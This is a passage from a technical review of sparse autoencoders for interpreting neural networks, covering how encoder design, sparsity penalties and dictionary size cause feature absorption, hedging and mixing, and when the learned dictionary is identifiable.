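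Nothing in the circle calculation depends on the radius, so it is odd that a varying distance stops the tiling. A circle twice as large needs codes twice as large, and 24 directions still give a lower loss than four. The likely explanation is the encoder. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent becomes active when the activation extends far enough along one direction, so on a circle of fixed size it is active over a fixed arc. With the same threshold, that arc is wider on a larger circle and disappears on a small enough one. TopK instead compares latents with one another, and when the offsets are small, doubling the length of an activation leaves their ranking the same. A TopK SAE might therefore keep tiling where a ReLU SAE stops. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU, so their reassuring result that tiling stops when the distance varies may not hold for TopK.

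## Which concepts the encoder can pick out

Researchers mostly label a latent by when it is active, which depends on its encoder weights and not on its decoder direction. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur and colleagues find that whether a single latent can be active for one concept and inactive for all others depends on the encoder's design.

### From projections to receptive fields

A standard encoder first computes a score for each latent, the latent's entry in Wx + b. It then projects the list of scores onto a fixed set, which means replacing it with the nearest list in that set. For ReLU, the set contains every list without negative entries, so the projection keeps the positive scores and sets the others to zero. For TopK, the set contains every list with at most k nonzero entries, so the projection keeps the k largest scores. JumpReLU combines a shifted ReLU with an on-off step,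 and the step is a projection onto the corners of a cube.

Training an SAE is then sparse coding with a restriction. The dictionary can adapt freely to the data, but the codes must be ones that a linear map followed by this projection can produce. Hindupur and colleagues call this a bilevel optimisation, with the dictionary in the outer problem and the projection in the inner one.

The projection determines the shape of a latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the latent is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when its own score passes a fixed threshold, regardless of the other latents, so its receptive field is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent is active when its score is among the k largest, so its boundaries also depend on the other latents' scores. Hindupur and colleagues analyse a TopK encoder in which all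 latents share one offset. All the boundaries then pass through a central point, and the receptive field is a union of wedges that widen outwards from it. Whether an activation falls inside the receptive field depends on its direction from the central point, not its distance.

For a latent to respond to only one concept, its receptive field must contain that concept's activations and no other concept's. With ReLU and JumpReLU, this requires linear separability, meaning that a flat boundary divides the concept from all the others. With TopK, each concept needs its own range of directions. Concepts should also have the same number of dimensions, because TopK gives every activation k latents regardless of how many dimensions its concept has.

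Half-spaces are common in practice. The Gemma Scope SAEs, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, use JumpReLU (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). BatchTopK makes latents compete during training but usually applies one fixed threshold afterward, which also gives half-spaces.

### Along a direction and still missed

Suppose three concepts produce activations at 1, 2 and 3 along a line. A threshold latent that is active at 2 must also be active at 1 or 3, so no such latent responds to the middle concept alone.

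The decoder can still rebuild all three points exactly, using a single direction with strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Data can therefore satisfy the assumption of linear decoding perfectly while violating that of linear separability. Hindupur and colleagues see this as a challenge to the usual argument for ReLU SAEs, which relies on the linear representation hypothesis. That hypothesis doesn't imply that a threshold can isolate each concept.

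Two latents together can still identify the middle concept. If one activates above 1.5 and the other above 2.5, the middle concept is present when only the first is active. The code keeps the information, but a researcher who labels latents one at a time will not find it.

TopK with a shared offset at zero also fails here, because all three points lie in the same direction. Giving each latent its own offset solves the problem. With k = 1 and scores of x + 4, 2x + 2.5 and 3x, the first latent has the highest score at x = 1, the second at x = 2 and the third at x = 3. The restriction to angles therefore comes from the shared offset, and competition between latents doesn't by itself impose it.

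### Prototypes instead of thresholds

Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE (sparsemax distance encoder) to show that a different encoder can remove these limits. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and its score is −λ times the squared distance from the activation to that point. Sparsemax then replaces the scores with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Latents whose scores are too far below the highest ones get exactly zero, so the number of active latents can vary between activations.

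With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, each of the three points on the line activates only its own latent. A point at 1.5 activates the first two latents with a strength of 0.5 each. Each latent's receptive field surrounds its prototype instead of extending indefinitely in one direction. SpaDE's training penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the squared distance between its prototype and the activation, which draws the prototypes towards the data.

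SpaDE also assumes that concepts lie far enough apart in Euclidean distance, as its designers acknowledge. They warn that its latents can become too specialised and cover narrow cases of a concept. They offer it as an example of fitting an encoder to expected data, and don't claim it is the best design for every purpose.

### Clusters, grammar and photographs

Hindupur and colleagues first compared ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE on six round clusters in a plane. The clusters were 60 degrees apart and alternated between distances of 1 and 3 from the centre. The near clusters lay inside the triangle formed by the far ones, so no straight line could separate a near cluster from all the others.

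F1 scores each latent by combining precision (how much of the latent's activity falls on the concept) with recall (how much of the concept activates the latent), and equals 1 when both are perfect. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a far cluster but at most 0.5 on a near one, while SpaDE reached 1 on both. ReLU and JumpReLU latents activate on a half-space, which explains why their score on the near cluster stayed below 1 but doesn't fully explain the limit of 0.5. A half-space can contain a near cluster and just one far cluster, which would give an F1 of 0.67. Part of the shortfall probably comes from training.

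TopK did only moderately well on both clusters. The theory doesn't predict this, because all six clusters lie in different directions from the centre. A more likely reason is that k was never below 4, which is more latents than a plane needs. TopK reached the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs by using two latents as coordinate axes. Anyone choosing by reconstruction error would have picked TopK over SpaDE, although TopK's latents matched the clusters less well.

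The second experiment tested the assumption of equal dimension, using clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so a k of 8 was enough for the smallest cluster but far too low for the largest. The other three designs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters, and at one setting SpaDE's average number of active latents nearly matched each cluster's dimension. This is a real drawback of fixing k, though a fairly predictable one, since a few directions can't reconstruct a cluster that spreads evenly across 126 dimensions. The comparison did not include BatchTopK, which lets the number of latents vary.

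The remaining experiments used activations from trained networks. One network was a two-layer transformer that had learned an artificial grammar with English-like word order. The concepts were parts of speech. SpaDE's most specific latents reached an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best sparsity level varied by part of speech. The comparison favoured the older designs, because Hindupur and colleagues reported the best of several settings for them but for SpaDE reused a setting from the artificial clusters.

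The other network was DINOv2, a vision model, tested on photographs from ten classes. SpaDE had the most specific latents across the classes, with an F1 score of 1 for tench, English springer, French horn and petrol pump. However, each SAE had only 200 latents for activations with 768 dimensions. SAEs normally have many more latents than the activations have dimensions, and the ranking might change at a normal size.

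Hindupur and colleagues take the uneven ReLU and JumpReLU scores as a sign that some of these concepts are less linearly separable than others. But a low score can also mean that a suitable flat boundary exists and training didn't find it. Six clusters are crowded in a plane, but in 768 dimensions a flat boundary can separate any one of ten compact clusters from the rest unless their centres are arranged very unusually. A linear probe trained on the class labels would distinguish the two explanations, because it also divides the space with a flat boundary.

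In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a blog post about the work, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a latent will never activate for a concept outside the encoder's geometric bounds. Their experiments support a milder claim, since ReLU latents did respond to the near clusters, but also to other clusters.

### Concepts that occur together

The concepts in all these tests were mutually exclusive. Each point belonged to one cluster, and each word had one part of speech. Hindupur and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it matters a good deal for language models, where one activation usually represents many concepts. For example, a token may be French, part of a date and part of a contract at once.

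A half-space suits concepts that combine freely. A latent for French should be active whenever the activation extends far enough in the French direction, whatever other concepts are present. A region around a prototype suits this less well, because French contracts and French poetry may lie far apart. Ten concepts that can each be present or absent need only ten half-spaces, but they form 1,024 combinations, each in a different part of activation space. SpaDE's decoder can handle such data. Hindupur and colleagues prove that codes summing to 1 can express any sparse sum of directions if the data is rescaled and the dictionary has one extra all-zero entry. The encoder is more likely to be the problem, because it compares prototypes with the whole activation.

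It is also unclear how often concepts in language models fail to be linearly separable. Hindupur and colleagues cite circular concepts, such as the days of the week, as examples. But a straight line can cut any arc off a circle, so a half-space can isolate each day from the other six. Similarly, a latent can cover a middle stretch of Claude's character counter because the curve bends through several dimensions. Middle values along a nearly straight line are harder to isolate. On a temperature scale, mild weather lies between cold and hot, like the middle cluster in the example. The two temperature latents that Goodfire describes cover the two ends of the scale, as half-spaces would, but two latents are very little evidence.

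There is firmer evidence that the encoder's geometry matters in a language model. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares SAEs for Qwen3-8B that score latents by inner product, the usual method, with SAEs that score them by cosine similarity. Both kinds had 65,536 latents and reconstructed the activations equally well. But when only the single most useful latent was used to detect a concept, the average score over eight datasets was 0.667 with inner product and about 0.81 with cosine similarity. Changing only the encoder can therefore alter what individual latents pick out, even when reconstruction is no better or worse. This result doesn't show that linear separability was the obstacle.

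SpaDE had less favourable results on OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) inserted illegal moves into games and tried to detect them from how much the network's activations, or an SAE's codes, changed from one move to the next. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the raw activations scored about 0.68. The best of eight SAE designs with similar sparsity was a gated SAE, which scored about 0.75. Gated SAEs use a separate linear threshold to decide whether each latent is active, so their receptive fields are half-spaces too.

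This test measures changes in the whole code, not whether one latent isolates one concept. The SAEs also differed in their training data and in how well they represented the board. The test therefore doesn't contradict the theory, but it also doesn't support the idea that SpaDE's advantage on exclusive clusters extends to other uses.

### The amortisation gap

An SAE's encoder has a second limitation, which is that its codes can fall short of the best ones even when the dictionary is exactly right. Sparse coding runs a separate search to find the code for each input, whereas the encoder computes each code in one pass. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the computation spent on training replaces the repeated searches, and they call the shortfall in the codes the amortisation gap.

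The earlier dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) shows how the gap arises. Take the activations (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.6, 0.8). The code with the smallest sum of strengths uses no latent for the first and one latent for each of the others, so the third latent should be active only at (0.6, 0.8). But that point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no half-plane contains it alone. A ReLU encoder must therefore get at least one of the four codes wrong, even with a perfect dictionary.

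O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version. Suppose that a network stores N features in M dimensions, with M smaller than N, and that two or more features can be present together. Their proof has three steps:

1. When only feature i is present, every other latent must be silent, so feature i may not push any of their scores above zero.
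2. When features i and j are both present, latent j must still report the correct strength. Feature i therefore may not lower latent j's score either, and must leave it unchanged.
3. Each feature must then affect only its own latent, which requires N independent scores. A linear map from M dimensions can supply at most M.

The theorem holds even when a proper search could recover every code. But its standard is exact strengths for every possible sparse combination, and O'Neill and colleagues point out that an encoder may still do well on most of the inputs it actually receives. The theorem shows that there is a gap between the encoder and a proper search, but not how large it typically is.

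In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations with 768 dimensions, each built from about 60 of 3,072 known directions. A ReLU SAE learned the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but the strengths it assigned to them had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true strengths. When the researchers kept the learned directions but searched for the strengths separately for each activation, instead of using the encoder, the correlation rose to 0.975. For a TopK SAE, the same change raised it from 0.86 to 0.95.

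A rough calculation suggests why one pass falls short. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036. If a latent's encoder weights match its decoder direction, 60 other active features of strength 1 will together shift its score by about 0.28. A threshold high enough to filter out this interference will also filter out weak features. A search can do better because it accounts for all the active features together.

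Searching for each code helps little when the dictionary is poor. When Choi and colleagues used about 12,000 true directions, the ReLU SAE's average similarity to them fell to 0.37, and searching for each code raised the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.17. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that learning the dictionary is the main problem, although it reports an amortisation gap across training-set sizes, numbers of latents and sparsity levels. The two problems may be connected, since training updates the dictionary using the encoder's imperfect codes. Choi and colleagues developed a method that searches for each code throughout training, corrects the strengths and discourages near-duplicate directions. It recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 of their artificial settings.

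The benefit is much less clear in language models. Choi and colleagues tested how well the single best latent could solve each of 113 classification tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, their method averaged 0.73 for Pythia-160M and 0.74 for GPT-2, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for BatchTopK. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a similar result for an SAE that refines each code over 20 steps. With 16,000 latents, this SAE's best single latents were 76.1% accurate on average, compared with 76.7% for one-pass BatchTopK. The SAE also did slightly worse on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether researchers can change one fact about an entity without disturbing others.

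O'Neill and colleagues found that giving the encoder an extra hidden layer greatly improved automated interpretability scores in GPT-2. Across 500 latents from each method, the median F1 score was 0.83 with the larger encoder and about 0.6 with the ordinary one. But sparse coding, which should have the smallest gap, also scored about 0.6. They attribute its low score to poorly tuned training, and say that the larger encoder's advantage still needs an explanation.

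They still take the result as refuting the view that an encoder must be simple for its latents to be interpretable. It doesn't settle Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger encoder might recover features the language model can't access, because a good description predicts when a latent is active, whether or not the language model uses the same information.

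## How the sparsity penalty merges and splits overlapping concepts

An SAE can misrepresent a network's features when some of them tend to occur together, as concepts in text usually do. This can happen even if every feature is a direction, few features are present at once, and all of them are at right angles to one another.

### Animals and dogs

Suppose a network represents "animal" with a direction A and "dog" with a perpendicular direction D, both of length 1. Every dog is an animal, so the activation for a dog is A + D, and the activation for any other animal is A. A faithful dictionary contains A and D. Its code for a dog has two active latents, each with a strength of 1, so the strengths add up to 2.

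A different dictionary also reconstructs everything perfectly, but with a lower sparsity penalty. It keeps A but replaces D with a direction of length 1 halfway between A and D. A single latent along this direction reconstructs the activation for a dog exactly, with a strength of 1.41. The code for other animals doesn't change. A one-layer encoder can produce these codes. If the first latent has encoder weights A − D, its score is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. A researcher would label that latent "animal", but it doesn't activate on dogs, which is called absorption.

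Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), who coined the term in *A is for Absorption*, prove that training can reach this dictionary gradually. They mix a growing share of A into the dog direction and subtract the same share of D from the animal latent's encoder weights. The reconstruction stays perfect throughout, while the penalty keeps falling. Their proof lets the dog direction grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the saving. If its length stays at 1, the sum still falls at every step:

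| Share of A in the dog direction | "Animal" strength on a dog | "Dog" strength on a dog | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The saving depends on D occurring only with A. If D could occur alone, the second dictionary would have to subtract A to rebuild it, which is impossible because strengths can't be negative. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, more general feature, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature's direction. When the specific feature came with the general one 95% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general latent stayed active at 0.67 instead of 1.

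Independent features can merge too if the dictionary has spare latents. An SAE with latents for "red" and "triangle" may add another for "red triangle". *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that this can lower L0 without affecting the reconstruction.

*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for the reverse error, in which specific concepts disappear into a general one. Suppose k kinds of fruit are present together, each adds its own detail of length α to a shared fruit direction, and every active latent adds λ to the loss. Separate latents for the kinds add kλ, while a single fruit latent adds λ plus kα² for the lost detail. The single latent therefore gives a lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), the threshold *HiPACE* derives. For two kinds with details of length 0.5, the threshold is 0.5.

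TopK SAEs don't penalize activation strength, so absorption helps them only when active latents are scarce, by freeing one to represent something else. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE that allowed two active latents per input. But the feature frequencies they chose imply an average of 2.14 features per input, so the limit was slightly too low.

### The word "short"

Spelling provides a real hierarchy with known answers. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues tested the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They gave the model examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder weights were closest to the probe's direction. No SAE's latents matched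 the probes.

One SAE had a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed roughly as much along the probe's direction. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, but had no significant effect if the component along the probe's direction was removed first. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" information that the "short" latent had absorbed.

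To count such cases, they used a three-step procedure:

1. Find the latents that together track a letter, adding another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps harmless splits, such as separate latents for capital and lower-case L, from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. Estimate how much each remaining latent affects the model's answer. A word counts as absorbed if the most influential latent has a similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next one by a clear margin.

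The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with the number of latents and with sparsity, as the calculation predicts, and differed widely between letters. Changing L0 didn't solve the problem. At low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and at high L0 they missed few but often fired on the wrong words.

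The procedure undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent stays weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the information about the letter to a different token. But spelling is close to a worst case for absorption, because a word's first letter never changes and most relations between concepts are looser. The experiments show that absorption is widespread across SAEs, but they don't show how much a typical latent misses.

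Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a general concept lost as the dictionary grows should return in a still larger one, provided the sparsity is right. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and tested hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. At every level of all three, recovery was best with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents, and some general concepts disappeared and came back. This is compatible with the animal calculation, because their theory limits the number of active latents instead of penalising how strongly they activate, and a generous enough limit removes the reward for absorption. They didn't test activations from inside a text-generating model.

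### Too few latents

Shrinking the dictionary reduces absorption but causes feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when a feature has no latent of its own, training mixes part of it into the latents of correlated features.

Suppose that 10% of inputs are dogs, 30% are other animals and the rest contain neither feature, and that the dictionary has only one latent. If the latent points along the animal direction A, it misses the dog feature in every dog, and the average squared error is 0.10. The best direction is tilted about 17 degrees towards the dog direction D, which lowers the error to 0.07. The sparsity penalty has little effect on this tilt, since the latent is active on the same inputs either way. With the tilt, the latent's strength is 0.96 for a cat and 1.25 for a dog, so anyone who reads its strength as the intensity of the animal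 feature would conclude that the feature is stronger in dogs than in cats.

If two features tend to exclude each other, the mixing is negative, meaning the latent for one includes a small negative component of the other. In simulations, a strong penalty on activation strengths could prevent positive mixing between loosely correlated features, but not negative mixing.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing the training. As a control, they trained the original SAEs for just as long without adding latents. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift more along the new latent's direction than along random directions. They found this shift at every SAE size from 128 to 65,536 latents, most strongly at 4,096 and below. In one SAE, a single added latent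 came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction had tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

That example fits hedging well, but what the general measure detects could also have another cause. When latents tile a circle, adding a new one shifts its neighbours even if they hadn't mixed any linear features. The measure can't distinguish this from hedging, so it probably overstates hedging to the extent that networks contain manifolds.

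### Too few active latents

A dictionary may have enough latents but allow too few to be active at once. For example, suppose two features P and Q are at right angles and occur equally often as P alone, Q alone and both together. The dictionary has two latents, but only one may be active at a time. If the latents point along P and Q, the error is 1 whenever both features occur, or 0.33 on average over the three cases. Turning the second latent 32 degrees from Q towards P lowers the average to 0.13, because the error rises slightly on inputs with Q alone but falls much more on inputs with both.

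*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found the same effect in artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. The mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0, so training to reduce error moves the SAE away from the true features. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started at the correct solution with its L0 set to 1.8 still drifted into mixtures. The mixing followed the correlations between features, including negative ones, and disappeared when the features were uncorrelated.

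Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. At low L0, this comparison would make them choose a false dictionary over a perfect one. Setting L0 too high also produced latents that mixed concepts, but many latents stayed correct.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect evidence of it. Latents that contain pieces of the same features should have more similar decoder directions. In the artificial data, the average similarity between these directions, ignoring sign, was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that detect concepts from a few latents also performed best near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

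That is good evidence that a very low L0 is harmful, but 200 isn't a universal target. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma 2 2B, single latents tracked letters best at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the layers and 50–100 in the second. Those experiments and the later classification tests used SAEs of different designs, and at least one of the later tests combined 16 latents per concept, which makes it easier to recover a concept spread over several latents. There may also be no single correct value, since at an L0 of 750 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become purer while others had become more mixed.

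### Too many active latents

Raising the limit on active latents can also make rare latents less consistent across paraphrases. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs with three dictionary sizes on GPT-2, setting k to 32, 64 or 128. For latents active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which they class as rare, the share that stayed active fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128. Dictionary size changed this share by only about two percentage points. Over the same increase in k, reconstruction error in the largest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89.

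They trace the loss to the cutoff between the k-th highest score and the next. At k = 128, these two scores differed by less than 0.01 on 54% of inputs, up from 10% at k = 32, so a small change of wording could change which of the two latents was kept. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, and those furthest from it in 0.6%.

This doesn't show that a low k gives truer latents. A latent that mixes several correlated features has more ways to stay active, so mixing could make it look more reliable. Some latents respond to particular words and should stop activating when the wording changes. The test also averaged activations over all the tokens in a text, although the SAEs were trained to reconstruct single-token activations. Averages blend many weak features, so more latents may fall near the cutoff than with single-token activations.

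Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a loss term that keeps a latent's score on the paraphrase above those of its closest competitors. On new texts, this raised the share of rare latents that stayed active by 8.8 points in GPT-2, and the reconstruction error barely changed (0.880 to 0.888). The share rose by 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B.

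### Remedies and their assumptions

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matryoshka training, the best-tested remedy for absorption. Suppose the smallest nested dictionary contains the animal latent but not the dog latent. On a dog, that dictionary's own reconstruction has an error of 2 if the animal latent is inactive and 1 if it is active. Unless λ is large, the added error outweighs the reduction in the sparsity penalty from absorption.

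Bussmann and colleagues give an example of the problem from a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including the name Lily. With 1,000 latents, the general latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones and were better for detecting and erasing concepts, but their reconstruction was slightly worse and they took modestly longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nesting doesn't guarantee that different training runs produce the same latents.

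The small inner dictionaries also bring back hedging. An inner dictionary with only an animal latent tilts it towards D for the same reason as the one-latent dictionary above. In the encoder, hedging adds some of D to the animal latent's weights and absorption subtracts some, so in *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues use each error to offset the other. They gave each of five nested dictionaries 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest counted about a third as much as the full dictionary. This beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on three of their measures, but heavier inner weights did better on a test of removing spurious concepts, for reasons they couldn't explain. They doubt that one set of weights can cancel both errors for every feature.

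Matryoshka training assumes that concepts run from general to specific. Brill (2024), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In a simplified model of data as randomly connected points, clusters contain smaller clusters, and Brill concludes that methods for finding features should favour hierarchies. This argument rests on a model of data rather than measurements of networks. A Matryoshka SAE puts broad concepts first because its loss rewards that order, so the order isn't evidence that the network arranges concepts the same way.

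Another remedy is to penalise similar decoder directions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) does this by adding their squared similarities to the loss of a TopK SAE. In the animal example, the absorbed pair has a similarity of 0.71 and the true pair has a similarity of 0, so the penalty favours the true pair. But a network's own directions may overlap, as those of neighbouring weekdays do, and this penalty would push their latents apart. After such training, one cannot infer from nearly perpendicular latents whether the network's concepts are perpendicular.

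Whether a penalty reduces absorption also depends on what it measures. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalizes similarity between each latent's encoder weights and the other latents' decoder directions, mainly to discourage duplicates. This wouldn't prevent absorption in the animal example, because the absorbed animal latent's encoder weights, A − D, are at right angles to the dog latent's decoder direction, making the penalty zero. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to scoring each input separately, and adds a penalty for inconsistency across inputs. It reports less of both without worse reconstruction.

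Correcting L0 takes a series of training runs, and starting with a high L0 helps. In the artificial data with a true L0 of 11, an SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

### Checks without ground truth

The usual scores don't reveal these errors. Absorption lowers L0 without hurting reconstruction. Hedging and an L0 limit that is too low both produce mixed latents, which reconstruct activations better than the true directions would with the same number of latents and the same L0.

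An L0 that is too low is the easiest problem to detect, because measuring the similarity between decoder directions requires no labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend this measure for ruling out values that are clearly too low, since the curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range. A user can test for hedging by adding latents and continuing the training, but this takes considerable compute and the uncertainty about manifolds remains. The paraphrase test takes less compute and finds fragile latents, but a stable latent can still be a mixture.

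Absorption is the hardest to find. The first-letter test doesn't need the network's true features, but it needs labelled examples of the concept. Without labels, one clue is a mismatch between a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction. The absorbed animal latent, for example, has encoder weights A − D and decoder direction A. Chanin and colleagues suggest this clue in *A is for Absorption*, but warn that a mismatch can have other causes. A user can also look for inputs that extend far along a latent's decoder direction while the latent is inactive, as dogs do in the example. In a real dictionary, overlapping directions would produce false alarms, so someone would still have to inspect each match. If an SAE turns up a concept that nobody had thought to label, such as a form of deception, there is no probe to show which instances its latent misses.

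## Tests on artificial data where the true features are known

With artificial activations, an experimenter can count how many of the true features an SAE finds. A low count can mean that the SAE missed features that could be recovered from the data, or that several dictionaries fit the data equally well, so no method could determine which is true. A dictionary is identifiable if no other dictionary fits the data as well, except one with the same directions in a different order.

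### When only one dictionary fits

Peng and colleagues proved that sparse, varied data can determine the dictionary, but their theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, which SAEs don't achieve on real activations. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a version that allows small reconstruction errors.

Their condition on the directions comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It is called restricted isometry, and a dictionary D satisfies it if

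(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z, with δ below 1. To see why this helps, suppose that two codes with k active latents each produce the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and D maps it to zero. If the inequality holds for codes with 2k nonzero entries, the left side allows this only when the difference is itself zero, so the two codes are the same.

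Nobody can check every combination of latents in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues require the inequality only for combinations that the data produce, namely the latents active on either of two inputs. They also assume a small error on almost every input, no two latents that always occur together, and sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that two SAEs that meet these conditions have nearly the same dictionary and codes, but they don't claim that the shared dictionary is the network's own. While checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it.

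They also construct a dictionary that fails the condition. It contains two perpendicular directions and two more in the same plane, and either pair can rebuild any activation in that plane if negative strengths are allowed. Two SAEs could learn this dictionary and still use different latents for the same activation.

Even when only one dictionary is correct, training may not find it. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent is active for both features and points halfway between them. The other is never active. The correct dictionary would have no error, but changing only the active latent's encoder weights, or only the decoder, can't lower the loss. They argue that training can get stuck at such points and prove that similar ones are common.

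Tang and colleagues also show that an SAE can reach zero error without recovering any true feature. In their analysis, features appear one at a time, and zero error means that the SAE reconstructs each one exactly. An SAE with the wrong dictionary can do this only by combining several latents for a feature, because a single latent can reconstruct a feature exactly only if its decoder direction matches the feature's. A strict limit on active latents can therefore remove some of the ambiguity, if the limit is right for the data.

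Other theorems for SAEs also hold only under narrow conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that SAEs recover all the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a particular training algorithm recovers every feature, even when features outnumber dimensions, if the data follow a specified statistical model. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a guarantee has to be checked again for each kind of feature and each way of computing the codes.

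### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose two independent features have normally distributed strengths with equal spread. A plot of one strength against the other forms a round cloud. Rotating the axes by any angle gives two new quantities that are also independent and normally distributed, so the original pair cannot be identified from the cloud.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this problem extends beyond round clouds. For any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to transform them so that every new factor depends on all the old ones, yet the new set has the same distribution. Any process that generates data from the old factors therefore has a counterpart that generates the same data from the new ones. No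 method can determine from the data alone which process produced them.

The theorem allows curved transformations and factors that aren't sparse, but an SAE's assumptions rule out most of these alternatives. If two perpendicular features rarely occur together, the activations lie mostly along two arms that meet at zero. Most of these points need only one latent with the true pair of directions but would need two with a rotated pair, so sparsity favours the true pair. But an SAE trained on a round cloud of points would also return directions, and those would reflect the penalty and the random starting weights.

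Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method can separate the factors in data only if it makes assumptions that narrow down its solutions and the data satisfy those assumptions. SAEs therefore have to make assumptions, and they should be judged by whether networks fit them. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, an older kind of model, on seven image datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

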